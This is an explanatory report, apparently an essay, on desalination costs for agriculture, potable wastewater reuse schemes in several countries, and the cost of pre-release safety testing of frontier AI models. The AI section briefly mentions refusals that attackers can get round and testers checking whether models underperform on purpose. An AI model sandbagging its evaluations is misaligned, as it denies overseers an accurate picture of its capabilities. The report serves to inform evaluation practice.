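Farmers have even more reason than cities to use cheaper water. In October 2026, the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Desalination Doesn’t Pencil Out for Western Agriculture* argued that desalination costs too much to replace large-scale irrigation water directly. KMJ's *Desalination Costs Limit Its Potential for Western Farm Irrigation* (2026) makes the same case with figures that appear to come from the federation. New seawater plants in California would produce water for $3,400 to $3,700 per acre-foot, about two and a half times the average of $1,444 in gross revenue that farms earn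 from each acre-foot they apply.

The federation is the country's largest farm lobby, and its members have an interest in this conclusion. If desalination can't replace river water, governments have a stronger reason to protect farmers' existing supplies. The cost estimate is also higher than some others in the table.

| Water or revenue | $ per acre-foot | $ per m³ |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's average price for desalinated water, 2022 | at least 925 | 0.75 |
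| Metropolitan's treated water, 2016 | about 940 | 0.76 |
| Average farm revenue from irrigation water, KMJ | 1,444 | 1.17 |
| Carlsbad, 2016 | 2,100–2,400 | 1.73–1.92 |
| Typical desalination cost, WestWater Research | 2,000–3,000 | 1.62–2.43 |
| New Californian plants, KMJ | 3,400–3,700 | 2.76–3.00 |

The conclusion holds even at Israeli prices. Water at $925 per acre-foot would take 64 percent of the average farm's gross revenue, and the farmer would still have to pay for labour, fertiliser, machinery and land. Better technology can't help much either. A plant as efficient as Shuaibah in Saudi Arabia uses about 2,900 kWh per acre-foot, and that electricity costs around $200 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Farmers in California's Imperial Valley, the largest user of Colorado River water, have long paid about $20 per acre-foot for their whole supply.

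Crops differ widely from the average. An acre of Californian almonds needs roughly 4 acre-feet of water a year and earns about $4,000 in a typical year. At $3,000 per acre-foot, the water alone would cost $12,000. An acre of strawberries needs about 3 acre-feet, or $9,000 worth, but can bring in more than $60,000. Some strawberry growers could afford desalinated water if they had no other source, although it would take much of their profit.

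Growers in Mexico already use desalinated water for export crops, with the help of subsidies, according to Stanford's Water in the West (2020). Small plants on farms could also desalinate brackish groundwater. Peter Fiske, director of an American desalination research alliance, says these plants could pay for themselves with broccoli, berries and nuts (*Can Desalination Quench Agriculture’s Thirst?*, Naked Capitalism, 2024, reprinted from Knowable Magazine). Inland farms would still need a way to dispose of the brine.

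Farmers could also benefit from desalination without buying any of the water. *Reducing Costs of Climate Adaptation*, a modelling study of the Rio Grande basin, found that both cities and farms would gain if cities used affordable desalinated seawater and left more of the river for irrigation. That depends on the price of desalinated water, and cities can often get water from farms for less. San Diego has a contract for up to 200,000 acre-feet a year of water that the Imperial Valley saves, mostly through more efficient irrigation. This is more than three times what the Carlsbad plant can produce.

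## Drinking recycled wastewater in Windhoek, Orange County, Singapore and Queensland

Cities that find desalinated seawater too expensive can purify their own wastewater instead, which usually costs less and remains available in a drought. Windhoek, the capital of Namibia, has piped purified wastewater straight back into its drinking supply since 1968, but few cities have followed. Seqwater's *Timeline* lists 38 recycling schemes worldwide since 1962, including some that are still only planned, while the world has about 18,000 desalination plants. The list is a selection and many of the desalination plants are small, but the gap is still very wide.

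### What each treatment step removes

Orange County, south of Los Angeles, purifies its wastewater in three steps after ordinary sewage treatment, each removing contaminants that the previous one lets through. Microfiltration forces the water through fibres with pores about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide. Reverse osmosis then pushes it through a membrane that blocks salts, viruses and nearly all organic chemicals. A few small molecules still pass through, including the solvent 1,4-dioxane and NDMA, a probable carcinogen that can form during disinfection. In the third step, ultraviolet light breaks NDMA apart and splits added hydrogen peroxide into hydroxyl radicals, which are reactive enough to destroy most other organic molecules, including 1,4-dioxane.

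Reverse osmosis leaves behind 15 to 50 percent of the water entering the membranes as a salty concentrate, according to the National Academies. A coastal city can send it out to sea, but an inland city may have no affordable way to get rid of it. EPA's *Appendix H*, a 2019 collection of reuse projects, describes this problem at Roseville in northern California. California requires reverse osmosis for this kind of reuse unless a city proves that another method works equally well, so Roseville planned to test one based on ozone.

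Windhoek is also far from the sea and uses no reverse osmosis. Its plant relies on a longer series of cheaper steps.

| Step | Where | What it removes or kills | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfiltration | Orange County | Particles, bacteria, parasites | Most viruses, anything dissolved |
| Reverse osmosis | Orange County | Salts, viruses, most organic chemicals | A few small molecules |
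| Ultraviolet light and peroxide | Orange County | Remaining microbes and organic molecules | Salts |
| Flotation and sand filtration | Windhoek | Particles and many microbes | Most dissolved substances |
| Ozone | Windhoek | Microbes; it also breaks up large organic molecules | Fragments of those molecules, salts |
| Activated carbon | Windhoek | The fragments, which bacteria on the carbon eat, and many other chemicals | Salts, some microbes |
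| Ultrafiltration | Windhoek | Bacteria, parasites, most viruses | Anything dissolved |
| Chlorine | Windhoek | Remaining bacteria and viruses | Salts, some parasites |

The Windhoek plant does not remove salt. *Global Potable Reuse Case Study 4* (Onyango, Leslie and Wood, 2014) lists chloride, nitrate and sulphate as substances the process does not remove. People add a little salt to water each time they use it, so salt would build up if the city drank only recycled water. Windhoek avoids this by mixing the recycled water with water from other sources.

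### How the energy and cost compare with other sources

Singapore's water sources can be compared fairly on energy use because one utility runs them all. *Communications on Technological Innovations* (2019) reports that treatment there uses 0.2 kWh/m³ for water from local reservoirs or Malaysia, 1.0 for recycled water and 3.6 for desalinated seawater. Recycling to drinking quality takes less than a third of the energy of desalination, but several times the 0.1 to 0.3 kWh/m³ that the National Academies give for reclaimed water in general.

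Bringing water from far away can also take a lot of energy. California's main aqueduct lifts water about 587 metres over the Tehachapi Mountains on its way to Los Angeles, which would take 1.6 kWh/m³ even with perfect pumps. One study cited by the National Academies estimated the total energy needed to supply water from different sources to a hypothetical utility in southern California, including the energy used to make equipment and pipes. The totals were 17 megajoules per cubic metre for recycled water, 18 for imported water and 41 to 42 for desalinated seawater. The recycled water was for irrigation and industry, which need less treatment than drinking water but a second set of pipes.

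Orange County's water district gave the National Academies its own comparison of costs in 2010.

| Source | $ per m³ |
|---|---|
| Recycled water, after subsidies and contributions | 0.48 |
| Imported water | 0.49 |
| Recycled water, full cost | 0.83 |
| Desalinated seawater, estimate | 0.97 |

The desalination estimate looks low, since water from the Carlsbad plant cost $1.73 to $1.92 six years later. Recycling was clearly cheaper than desalination. But without outside money, recycled water would have cost about 70 percent more than the imported water it replaced, so subsidies probably made the decision much easier.

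Costs vary widely between schemes. Among six American schemes that reported to the National Academies, they ranged from $0.18 per cubic metre, at one in Georgia that uses artificial wetlands, to $1.34 at West Basin near Los Angeles. Reuse is usually cheaper than desalination, but Sydney Water estimated that recycled drinking water would have cost Sydney more.

### Why Windhoek began in 1968

Windhoek has no river that flows all year. Its population grew quickly after the Second World War, its wells were running down, and a drought in the 1950s forced the city to ration water. Bringing water from other regions was too expensive. A commission concluded that reusing wastewater was the economical solution, according to Water360's *Wingoc, Namibia*. Engineers tested the process for several years before the recycling plant opened, and at first it met up to 12 percent of daily demand.

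Windhoek had little choice but to recycle its wastewater. Most residents had no say in the decision, because South Africa governed Namibia under apartheid in 1968 and Black residents had no vote. The plant's opening is therefore little evidence of whether the public would have agreed. Independent Namibia's choice to expand the scheme is better evidence. A new plant opened in 2002 and can make about 21,000 cubic metres a day. Recycled water now provides around a quarter of the supply for the city of 460,000.

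The new plant cost about €12.5 million. Repaid over 25 years at 5 percent interest, that comes to 12 euro cents per cubic metre at full output, less than the 15 US cents for Israel's Sorek desalination plant.

No country had rules for direct reuse when Windhoek started, so the city wrote its own. It keeps industrial waste out of the sewage that feeds the plant. Instruments send readings to the control room every two seconds, and if a reading is outside its limits, the plant stops supplying the city and sends the water back for treatment. Onyango and colleagues describe a contract that fines the private operator if water quality is poor after any treatment step, not only the last. An outside company audits the plant every year.

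Over ten years, researchers found no more diarrhoeal disease in residents who drank the recycled water than in those who did not. Their study ended in 1983 and could not have detected slower effects, such as cancer from traces of chemicals. Nobody has reported an outbreak linked to the water in more than half a century.

### How Orange County made recycled water ordinary

Orange County first used recycled water to keep seawater out of its aquifer. By the 1960s, farms and towns had pumped out so much groundwater that salt water was seeping in. In 1976 the water district opened Water Factory 21, which purified wastewater, partly with reverse osmosis, and injected it through 23 wells along the coast. The injected water raised the pressure underground and held the sea back. Some of it also mixed with the drinking supply, but the public knew the project mainly as a barrier against seawater.

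In the 1990s the county needed more water for the barrier and for its growing population. Its sanitation district also had more wastewater than its pipe to the ocean could carry, and a second pipe would have cost $200 million. The two agencies agreed to build a much larger recycling plant, the Groundwater Replenishment System, which opened in January 2008 at a cost of $481 million. Repaying that on the usual terms of 25 years at 5 percent takes 35 cents per cubic metre. Recycling the wastewater also avoided the cost of the second pipe, a saving that desalination can't provide. Subtracting that saving lowers the repayment to 21 cents, about a fifth of the figure for Carlsbad.

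The agencies began promoting the project nearly ten years before it opened. They briefed politicians and journalists, recruited doctors and community leaders to speak for it, and gave tours. According to EPA, the agencies expected people to call it "toilet-to-tap" and prepared for organised opposition. It is unclear how much the campaign achieved, because residents had already lived with Water Factory 21 for three decades without harm. The aquifer probably helped too, because the water spends months underground and comes out of the same wells as before, so people don't have to think of it as sewage.

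The plant started at 70 million US gallons (265,000 cubic metres) a day and reached 100 million in 2015. In 2023 the district finished expanding it to 130 million gallons a day, enough for about a million people.

### How Singapore introduced NEWater

Singapore gets plenty of rain but has little land to store it, and it has long bought water from Malaysia. Its governments have treated this dependence as a threat to national security. Singapore first tried recycling wastewater in the 1970s but did not succeed. It later sent a team to study American plants and introduced recycled water under the brand NEWater in 2002.

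Singapore's government prepared the public before supplying the water. It took journalists to Orange County to see a working scheme. On the national holiday in 2002, 60,000 people received bottles of NEWater to toast the country, and the prime minister drank it in public, according to WSP's *Navigating the Waters of Change*. A visitor centre opened the following year. In a poll at the end of 2002, 82 percent of respondents said they would drink NEWater directly, and another 16 percent said they would drink it mixed with reservoir water.

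Singaporeans have had to drink very little NEWater, the country's recycled wastewater. Singapore's water utility began by adding about 9,000 cubic metres a day to its reservoirs, and most NEWater still goes through separate pipes to factories and cooling systems. Computer chip makers want it because it is purer than tap water. By 2019 the country's five NEWater plants could make about 555,000 cubic metres a day, up to 40 percent of national demand. In a record dry spell in early 2014, the utility added up to 136,000 cubic metres a day to the reservoirs and avoided the rationing that some Malaysian cities had to impose.

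Supplying industry first gave the plants a track record before many people depended on them for drinking water. Singapore's government also faced little organised opposition, and no local council or referendum could stop the project. Other cities can build a similar visitor centre more easily than they can reproduce those political conditions.

### Why Queensland built a scheme and then barely drank from it

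Toowoomba, an inland city west of Brisbane, was under severe water restrictions when its council proposed recycling wastewater for drinking. Local politicians liked the idea at first. Opponents formed a group called Citizens Against Drinking Sewage, and in a referendum on 29 July 2006 residents rejected the plan by 62 percent to 38. Researchers have cited fears about health, worries about the city's image and the influence of well-known opponents as reasons for the result.

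The city still needed water. In 2008 the authorities announced a pipeline from Wivenhoe Dam, Brisbane's main reservoir, which cost more than the recycling plant would have. Queensland was then planning to add water recycled from Brisbane's sewage to the same dam, so the pipeline could have brought recycled water to the city even though its voters had refused to recycle their own sewage.

That plan was the Western Corridor Recycled Water Scheme, which the state completed in December 2008. It cost more than A$2.7 billion, including pipelines, and could produce up to 232,000 cubic metres a day. The government had ordered it during the drought, but by the time it was ready, rain had begun to fill the dams and many people still opposed drinking the water. The scheme supplied power stations and other industry, then closed. According to one submission to a parliamentary inquiry, it supplied 5.6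 million cubic metres of recycled water, all of it to industry, which is about 24 days of production at full capacity. The state can restart it for drinking if the region's dams fall below 40 percent.

Besides facing mistrust, the scheme was expensive. It cost about A$32 per cubic metre of yearly capacity, compared with A$24.50 for the Gold Coast desalination plant, which the same government built in the same drought. Critics could reasonably argue that the recycling scheme cost too much, and it would have sat idle some of the time once rain returned, even if everyone had been willing to drink the water. But the state restarted its desalination plant to cover floods and maintenance, and never used the recycling scheme that way.

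Australians elsewhere have accepted recycled water. Perth began adding it to an aquifer in 2017, after years of trials and with rainfall still declining.

### What newspapers told the public

*Communications on Technological Innovations* compares the words and phrases that newspapers, politicians and water managers in Singapore, California and Queensland used about recycled water and the technology behind it. It covers every digitally available article that mentioned recycled drinking water in *The Straits Times*, the *Orange County Register* and Queensland's *Courier-Mail* between January 2000 and June 2018. It also draws on ten years of the *Los Angeles Times* and on the politicians' and water managers' speeches and statements.

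*The Straits Times* was almost always positive and wrote about advanced membranes, clean water and national self-sufficiency. The Californian papers reported people's disgust, including the phrase "toilet to tap", but usually explained the treatment in response. The *Courier-Mail* seldom described the treatment and wrote mostly about sewage, suspicious test results and cost. Singapore's officials all supported the technology, while Queensland's politicians attacked each other over it.

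The study argues that the coverage strongly influenced public opinion, but acknowledges that it can't draw a direct correlation. It did not measure what readers believed before or after reading the coverage, and it used these three places because their outcomes were already known. Newspapers may have followed public opinion instead of leading it, and most of the articles appeared after Toowoomba had voted. For Singapore, the study searched for "NEWater", the government's brand name, which would tend to find friendlier articles. *The Straits Times* also has much less freedom to criticise its government than the other newspapers. A Singaporean university paid for the research.

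Surveys suggest that information has a smaller effect. In California in January 2016, 83 percent of people said they were very or somewhat willing to use recycled water in daily life. Among those who received an explanation of the process, 89 percent were willing to drink it. The gain was only six points, and a large majority were already willing. A project can fail even when most people would accept it, because a determined minority may frighten a council.

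### How San Diego and Los Angeles changed their minds

San Diego proposed recycled drinking water in the 1990s. Opponents popularised the phrase "toilet to tap" there too, and the city gave up the plan in 1999. Los Angeles abandoned a similar project in the same decade.

San Diego tried again with a small demonstration plant, which it approved in 2009. The plant made 3,800 cubic metres of water a day, none of which went to customers. Residents could tour it, and the city ran more than 9,000 tests on the water. Support in the city's surveys rose substantially between 2004 and 2012, and project staff considered the tours the main reason. But San Diego's need for water had also become more obvious, since the region imported over 85 percent of its supply from rivers that were becoming less reliable.

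The city wants recycled water to meet a third of its needs by 2035, about 40 years after the first proposal. It planned to open its first full-size plant in 2023, but according to WSP the plant was still under construction after that date. A new Los Angeles project to replenish groundwater with purified wastewater is the largest active water project in California, according to Engineering News-Record's *Southern California Agencies Mount Massive Push for Water Reuse* (2026).

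Orange County and San Diego lost decades mainly because residents and politicians did not want the water. Better technology can't explain much of the change, because Orange County was already testing microfiltration, reverse osmosis and ultraviolet light with peroxide in 1995, and San Diego's demonstration plant used the same three steps.

### What American states require for direct reuse

When recycled water is first held in an aquifer or reservoir, operators may have weeks or months to find a fault at the treatment plant before anyone drinks the water. With direct reuse they may have only hours, so regulators ask for more treatment steps and constant monitoring.

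California took a long time to allow direct reuse. In 2014 the state finished its rules for putting recycled water into aquifers, and in 2018 it finished those for reservoirs. An expert panel had concluded in 2016 that rules for direct reuse were feasible, and a law then required the state to adopt them by December 2023. Regulators adopted them that month.

The rules state the required removal of germs in "logs", or tenfold reductions, so six logs leave one germ in a million. For direct reuse, treatment has to provide 20 logs for viruses, 14 for the parasite *Giardia* and 15 for *Cryptosporidium*, counted from raw sewage. For reuse through an aquifer, the figures are 12, 10 and 10. Nobody could measure a 20-log reduction directly, because sewage doesn't contain enough viruses. Regulators instead credit each treatment step with a number of logs, require instruments to show that the step is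 working, and add up the credits. The large total means the water should still be safe if one step fails. Windhoek's target for the two parasites is six logs, but its plant starts from sewage already treated in several stages.

Colorado and Arizona have also adopted rules for direct reuse, and Texas decides case by case. The federal government regulates tap water and sewage discharge but has no separate rules for reuse. Water Online's *Inside The Blueprint To Standardize State Water Reuse Regulations* (2026) reports that the lack of common standards often stalls projects before construction begins.

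Wichita Falls, Texas, shows how quickly a state can act in an emergency. In 2011 the level of its two lakes fell from 88 to 55 percent, and the city told regulators that it might run out of water by 2014 (Dahl (2014), in *Advanced Thinking*). The city compared 22 options and chose reuse in April 2012. It already owned a reverse osmosis plant for salty lake water, so it needed only a 21-kilometre pipeline from its sewage works, and the scheme cost $13 million in total.

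Texas made the city run the system for 45 days and release the water into a river while the state and the city tested it. The state then asked for another 30 days of tests, some of which required new laboratory methods. It issued the permit on 28 June 2014, and residents were drinking the water 11 days later. Operators mixed the recycled water with an equal amount of lake water and treated the mixture again. The recycled water met a third of the city's demand. The city had always intended the arrangement to be temporary and later switched to indirect reuse through one of its lakes.

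Residents could see the lakes shrinking, which probably persuaded them more than any publicity did. The project was also fast because it used equipment that the city had bought for another purpose. El Paso, also in Texas, had no such emergency. In 2013 it found that 84 percent of its customers supported direct reuse. It planned to open a plant in 2018, but construction did not start until 2025.

### Why Reno needed more than 15 years

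Reno, Nevada, began studying purified wastewater in 2008. Builders broke ground on the plant on 31 August 2026, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Potable water project breaks ground in Northern Nevada* (2026). Heath (2026) reports in *Nevada’s first wastewater-to-drinking-water plant breaks ground in Reno* that construction should last until autumn 2029 and that the water could reach taps by the early 2030s. If that schedule holds, the project will have taken more than 20 years from the first study to the delivery of drinking water.

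Reno's plant will use flotation, ozone, activated carbon and ultraviolet light, much like Windhoek's, because the city has no cheap way to dispose of salty concentrate. AWWA's *Reno investing in unique reuse techniques for future water supplies* (2023) describes how the water will first irrigate alfalfa while engineers check that the process works. It will then spend several years in an aquifer before wells bring it up for drinking.

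The delay came from research, trials, design and planning for the first scheme of its kind in the state. Public opposition doesn't seem to have caused it, since the local water authority describes the reception as very positive. Reno also had water from the Truckee River, so it could wait.

In 2023, Reno's plant was expected to cost $120 million and produce 2 million gallons (7,600 cubic metres) of water a day. Repaying that over 25 years at 5 percent takes about $3.08 per cubic metre, three times the figure for Carlsbad. The cost is high partly because the plant is small and partly because it includes a lot of testing that later plants in Nevada may not need. In return, Reno gets a local water supply that doesn't depend on the river.

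### Whether cost or mistrust held reuse back

The National Academies asked utilities why they had chosen reuse, but only 14 replied. About a third of them named cost as an advantage, but it was rarely the deciding factor. More often, utilities chose reuse because they wanted a supply that would survive droughts or had few other sources. All 14 already supplied recycled water, so their answers can't explain why other cities decided against it.

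*Membrane-Based Processes Used in Municipal Wastewater Treatment for Water Reuse* reports that only 2.3 percent of the world's reused water is for drinking, and attributes this to health fears and the expense of advanced treatment. The expense helps explain why cities use most recycled water on fields and in factories, which need less treatment, but not why a city would choose desalination, which usually costs even more. *Evaluating the sustainability of indirect potable reuse and direct potable reuse* observes that people often turn to saving water or to desalination before they consider drinking recycled water. During the Millennium Drought, for example, Australian governments ruled out drinking recycled water because of public opposition and bought desalination plants.

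Public mistrust and a lack of rules therefore seem to have held back reuse more than cost did, at least in cities that could choose between reuse and desalination. WSP, a consultancy that works for water utilities, calls legislation the biggest obstacle in many places. The United States now relies more on reuse than on seawater desalination, which suggests that reuse, the cheaper option, can prevail once regulators and the public accept it.

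The level of risk alone can't explain the mistrust, because many people already drink other cities' wastewater. Towns release treated sewage into rivers, and towns downstream draw their water from the same rivers. One American assessment found that the amount of sewage entering rivers upstream of drinking water plants rose by 68 percent between 1980 and 2008. In 6 of the 25 cities it examined, wastewater made up more than a tenth of the source water in average conditions, above the limit that California's health department had recommended. *Drivers of Microbial Risk for Direct Potable Reuse and de Facto Reuse* notes that officials often don't recognise this as reuse. A city that draws on such a river usually needs no reuse permit, even if its treatment removes less than Reno's new plant will.

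## Testing frontier AI models before release and what it costs

AI developers test frontier models before release, much as Texas regulators had Wichita Falls' recycled water tested before residents drank it. The published costs of these model tests are tiny compared with the cost of developing a model. Testing costs will probably rise, because more capable models can attempt longer tasks and the best models aren't getting cheaper fast enough to offset the longer tests.

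### The steps of a testing campaign

Developers begin by choosing which dangers to test for. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, lists help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI research that a model does on its own. Experts describe how an attack might unfold and look for bottlenecks, the steps that currently stop most people. If novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, testers need to find out whether the model can supply those skills. This work takes experts' time but almost no compute.

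Engineers then build harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous work. To judge how hard a task is, they often have skilled people attempt it. The evaluator METR collected 71 expert attempts at the seven AI research tasks in its RE-Bench set, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face article linked to the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes sharing test results. Testers can reuse such tasks until models solve nearly all of them.

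Testers next try to draw out the model's full ability, a process developers call elicitation. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may only reflect refusals, which attackers can sometimes get round. Testers therefore use a version trained to refuse less, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous subject. They also try different instructions and tools, and check whether the model is underperforming on purpose. This work takes some compute and a lot of skilled engineering. The Forum's guide suggests matching the effort to what a real attacker could manage.

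Running the tasks usually takes most of the compute, partly because testers repeat each one. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 59 percent chance of failing five attempts in a row. Testers would need 29 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker may be able to keep trying, so a rare success can still be dangerous.

Grading is cheap when a program can check the result, for example by looking for a piece of text the model had to steal. For open-ended work, testers often use another model as the judge. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, the runs cost about $1,812 and the grading another $1,131, or 38 percent of the total. Running one older model on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce AI research papers, costs about $400 per paper. A small judge adds $66 per paper, but a stronger one would add about $830.

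Experts then review the results to see whether each failure came from the model or from a fault in the test. On two of the benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that Hugging Face describes, faults in the test environment affected about 40 percent of runs. The experts also judge how close the model is to a danger level the company set in advance.

If the model gets past every bottleneck, the developer may run a trial in which novices attempt a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some with only ordinary online resources. Such a trial needs participants, laboratories and safety precautions, but little compute. The Frontier Model Forum calls these trials extremely resource-intensive and says they may not be feasible for every model.

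In 2025, automated comparisons with older models took a few days, and bottleneck tests took up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results were worrying. Developers can shorten automated tests by running many tasks at once, but they can't speed up expert review this way. Close to launch, time may be scarcer than compute, especially for outside testers with only brief access.

### What published tests cost

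The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. This works out to less than $2 per run and about $4,400 per model. Repeating every run so that each was done eight times would bring the total to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Most of these benchmarks measure useful skills such as coding and web browsing, but safety tests incur costs in the same way.

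Repeated runs are worth having because they show how consistently agents solve each task, which a single run can't. On TAU-bench, which includes customer-service tasks, agents' success rate fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when they had to succeed in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2 percent (0.6^8), so the agents must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

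The table gives the cost of putting one model or agent through several tests. All the figures come from Hugging Face except those for Risky-Bench, a safety test of agents that help with everyday tasks.

| Test | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-Bench | about 1,000 runs of 20 turns each | $50–500 |
| RE-Bench | 7 AI research tasks, 8 hours each, chips only | $140–840 |
| GAIA | varied tasks for a general assistant | $8–2,829 |
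| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

*Risky-Bench* (2026) reports a cost of about $1,500 for seven models, which looks too low because its own token counts and prices give a total of about $2,400. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, the same number of tokens would cost $2,800 for a single model, which is still cheap for a thousand runs.

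Spending more on a test doesn't reliably reveal more of what a model can do, so a high cost is poor evidence that the test was thorough. On the GAIA benchmark, one agent scored 28.5 percent for $2,828, while another scored 57.6 percent for $1,686.

Much of the cost of an agent evaluation comes from rereading, because the model takes in the whole record of its work at each step. In *LongSearchEval*, the agents read about 46 tokens for every token they wrote. Providers can store, or cache, text that a model has already read and charge much less for reading it again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. At these prices, the runs in *LongSearchEval* would cost about $24,700 with no caching and about $3,000 if nearly all the input came from the cache. An estimate based on token counts could therefore be wrong by a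 factor of eight without separate counts for cached and uncached input. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends that coding benchmarks report cached, uncached and generated tokens separately, along with the actual bill.

### Why agent evaluations are hard to shorten

Question-and-answer tests contain a lot of repetition. HELM, a large collection of such tests from 2022, cost roughly $100,000 in total to run on 30 models. Researchers later found they could rank the models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less compute. Another team cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated models' scores with an error of about 2 percent. This works because a few questions account for most of the differences between models.

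The best reported saving for agent evaluations is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each task takes many steps and its result varies between runs, so testers learn less from each task and can't drop as many. With that saving, the $320,000 programme with eight repeats would cost $91,000 to $160,000, more than twice the cost of running every task once.

Safety testers may not be able to save even that much. The method keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30 to 70 percent of the time, because these best distinguish the models. But a new danger is most likely to appear on tasks that earlier models almost never solved, and the method would remove those tasks. Testers also can't determine from a ranking whether a model has crossed a danger level.

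Tests that require the model to train other models are even harder to shorten. Each attempt at an RE-Bench task can run for eight hours on up to six expensive chips, and cutting that time would change what the test measures.

### How testing compares with the cost of development

Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million. Testing one model on all nine benchmarks eight times would add less than 0.1 percent to that. Training the released model also uses only a small part of developers' research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divided their research compute. The last column shows how much a much larger testing programme, costing $10 million a year, would add.

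| Company | Research compute over a year | Final training runs | $10 million of testing as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 4.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 7.1% |

Energy makes up 30 percent of the cost of desalination, while the published tests make up a far smaller share of the cost of a frontier model. For a company the size of OpenAI, the compute cost is a weak excuse for testing too little. The same tests are a much greater financial burden for a small developer.

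These comparisons rely on public figures, which leave out most of what the laboratories spend, including the cost of staff, human trials and special low-refusal versions of a model. The figures also cover only one round of testing per model, though many developers test repeatedly during training. For Pythia, a family of small research models with 2,464 saved versions, testing every version could cost more than the main training. Running a $36,000 set of tests on 100 versions of a model would cost a large developer $3.6 million, less than 0.1 percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

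The actual share isn't public. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, and their estimates don't separate safety testing from other research. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose that regulators require itemised reports. Some laws apply only to models whose development exceeds a set cost or amount of compute. Under the proposal, work done only to reduce risks to society wouldn't count towards those limits, so extra safety testing couldn't bring a company under a law. Because this exemption would tempt companies to label ordinary development as safety work, the proposal requires a justification that auditors can check. Regulators could also use the reports to see how much developers spend on testing.

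### How the token budget changes the result

Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on each task, and a low limit can make a capable model look weak. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this effect using a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete 80 percent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

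Models run out of tokens first on the longest tasks. An expert would need about 20 hours to break completely into The Last Ones, a practice network that AISI built. No model managed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have missed this ability, while an attacker could have paid for a longer run.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked whether larger budgets help in other fields. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, running each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was right and five times without. The table shows the average gain from going beyond the usual budget.

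| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
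| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Larger budgets made little difference in medicine, and in software engineering the usual budgets were already large. Testers can therefore save compute in some fields without missing much. The mathematics result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 when they weren't. An attacker often knows whether a break-in has worked, so tests with feedback probably measure hacking ability better.

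McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI results from 71 cybersecurity tasks. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even the 14-hour horizon is probably too low. They also found that newer models usually gain more from large token budgets. Testing with a fixed budget may therefore underestimate each new model's ability by more than the last one's.

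Running all 71 tasks five times at the full budget of 50 million tokens per attempt would take up to 17.75 billion tokens per model. If the mix of input and output were the same as in *LongSearchEval*, this would cost between $19,000 and $154,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, depending on caching. A budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt would cost a twentieth as much. These are upper limits, because a run ends early when the model succeeds. On the same assumptions, a single attempt at the full budget would cost about $50 to $430, which many criminals could afford.

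Testers may get more from the same budget by changing how they divide it among attempts. When an agent's record gets too long, it replaces the older parts with a summary. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that after the first few summaries, extra tokens help no more than starting again and keeping the best attempt. With a total of 100 million tokens on one packing puzzle, three sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones. But McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped least on tasks such as breaking into a network, where an agent builds on its earlier work in the same computer environment.

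### How fast token prices would have to fall

AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time it would take a person, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. If a task takes a person twice as long, a model needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI had earlier estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks doubles every 4.7 months. From these two results one can work out how quickly tokens must get cheaper for the cost of testing to stay the same:

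- A year contains 12 / 4.7 = 2.55 doublings, so the longest tasks that models can do become 2^2.55 = 5.9 times as long.
- Tokens per task grow by a factor of between 5.9^0.7 = 3.5 and 5.9^1.0 = 5.9.
- The cost per task stays the same only if the price per token falls by between 1 − 1/3.5 = 71 percent and 1 − 1/5.9 = 83 percent a year.

By some measures, prices are falling that fast. The research group Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used more models, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price of a single token, because newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question. It found a slower decline, with the cost of a given score falling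 by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, or 80 to 90 percent.

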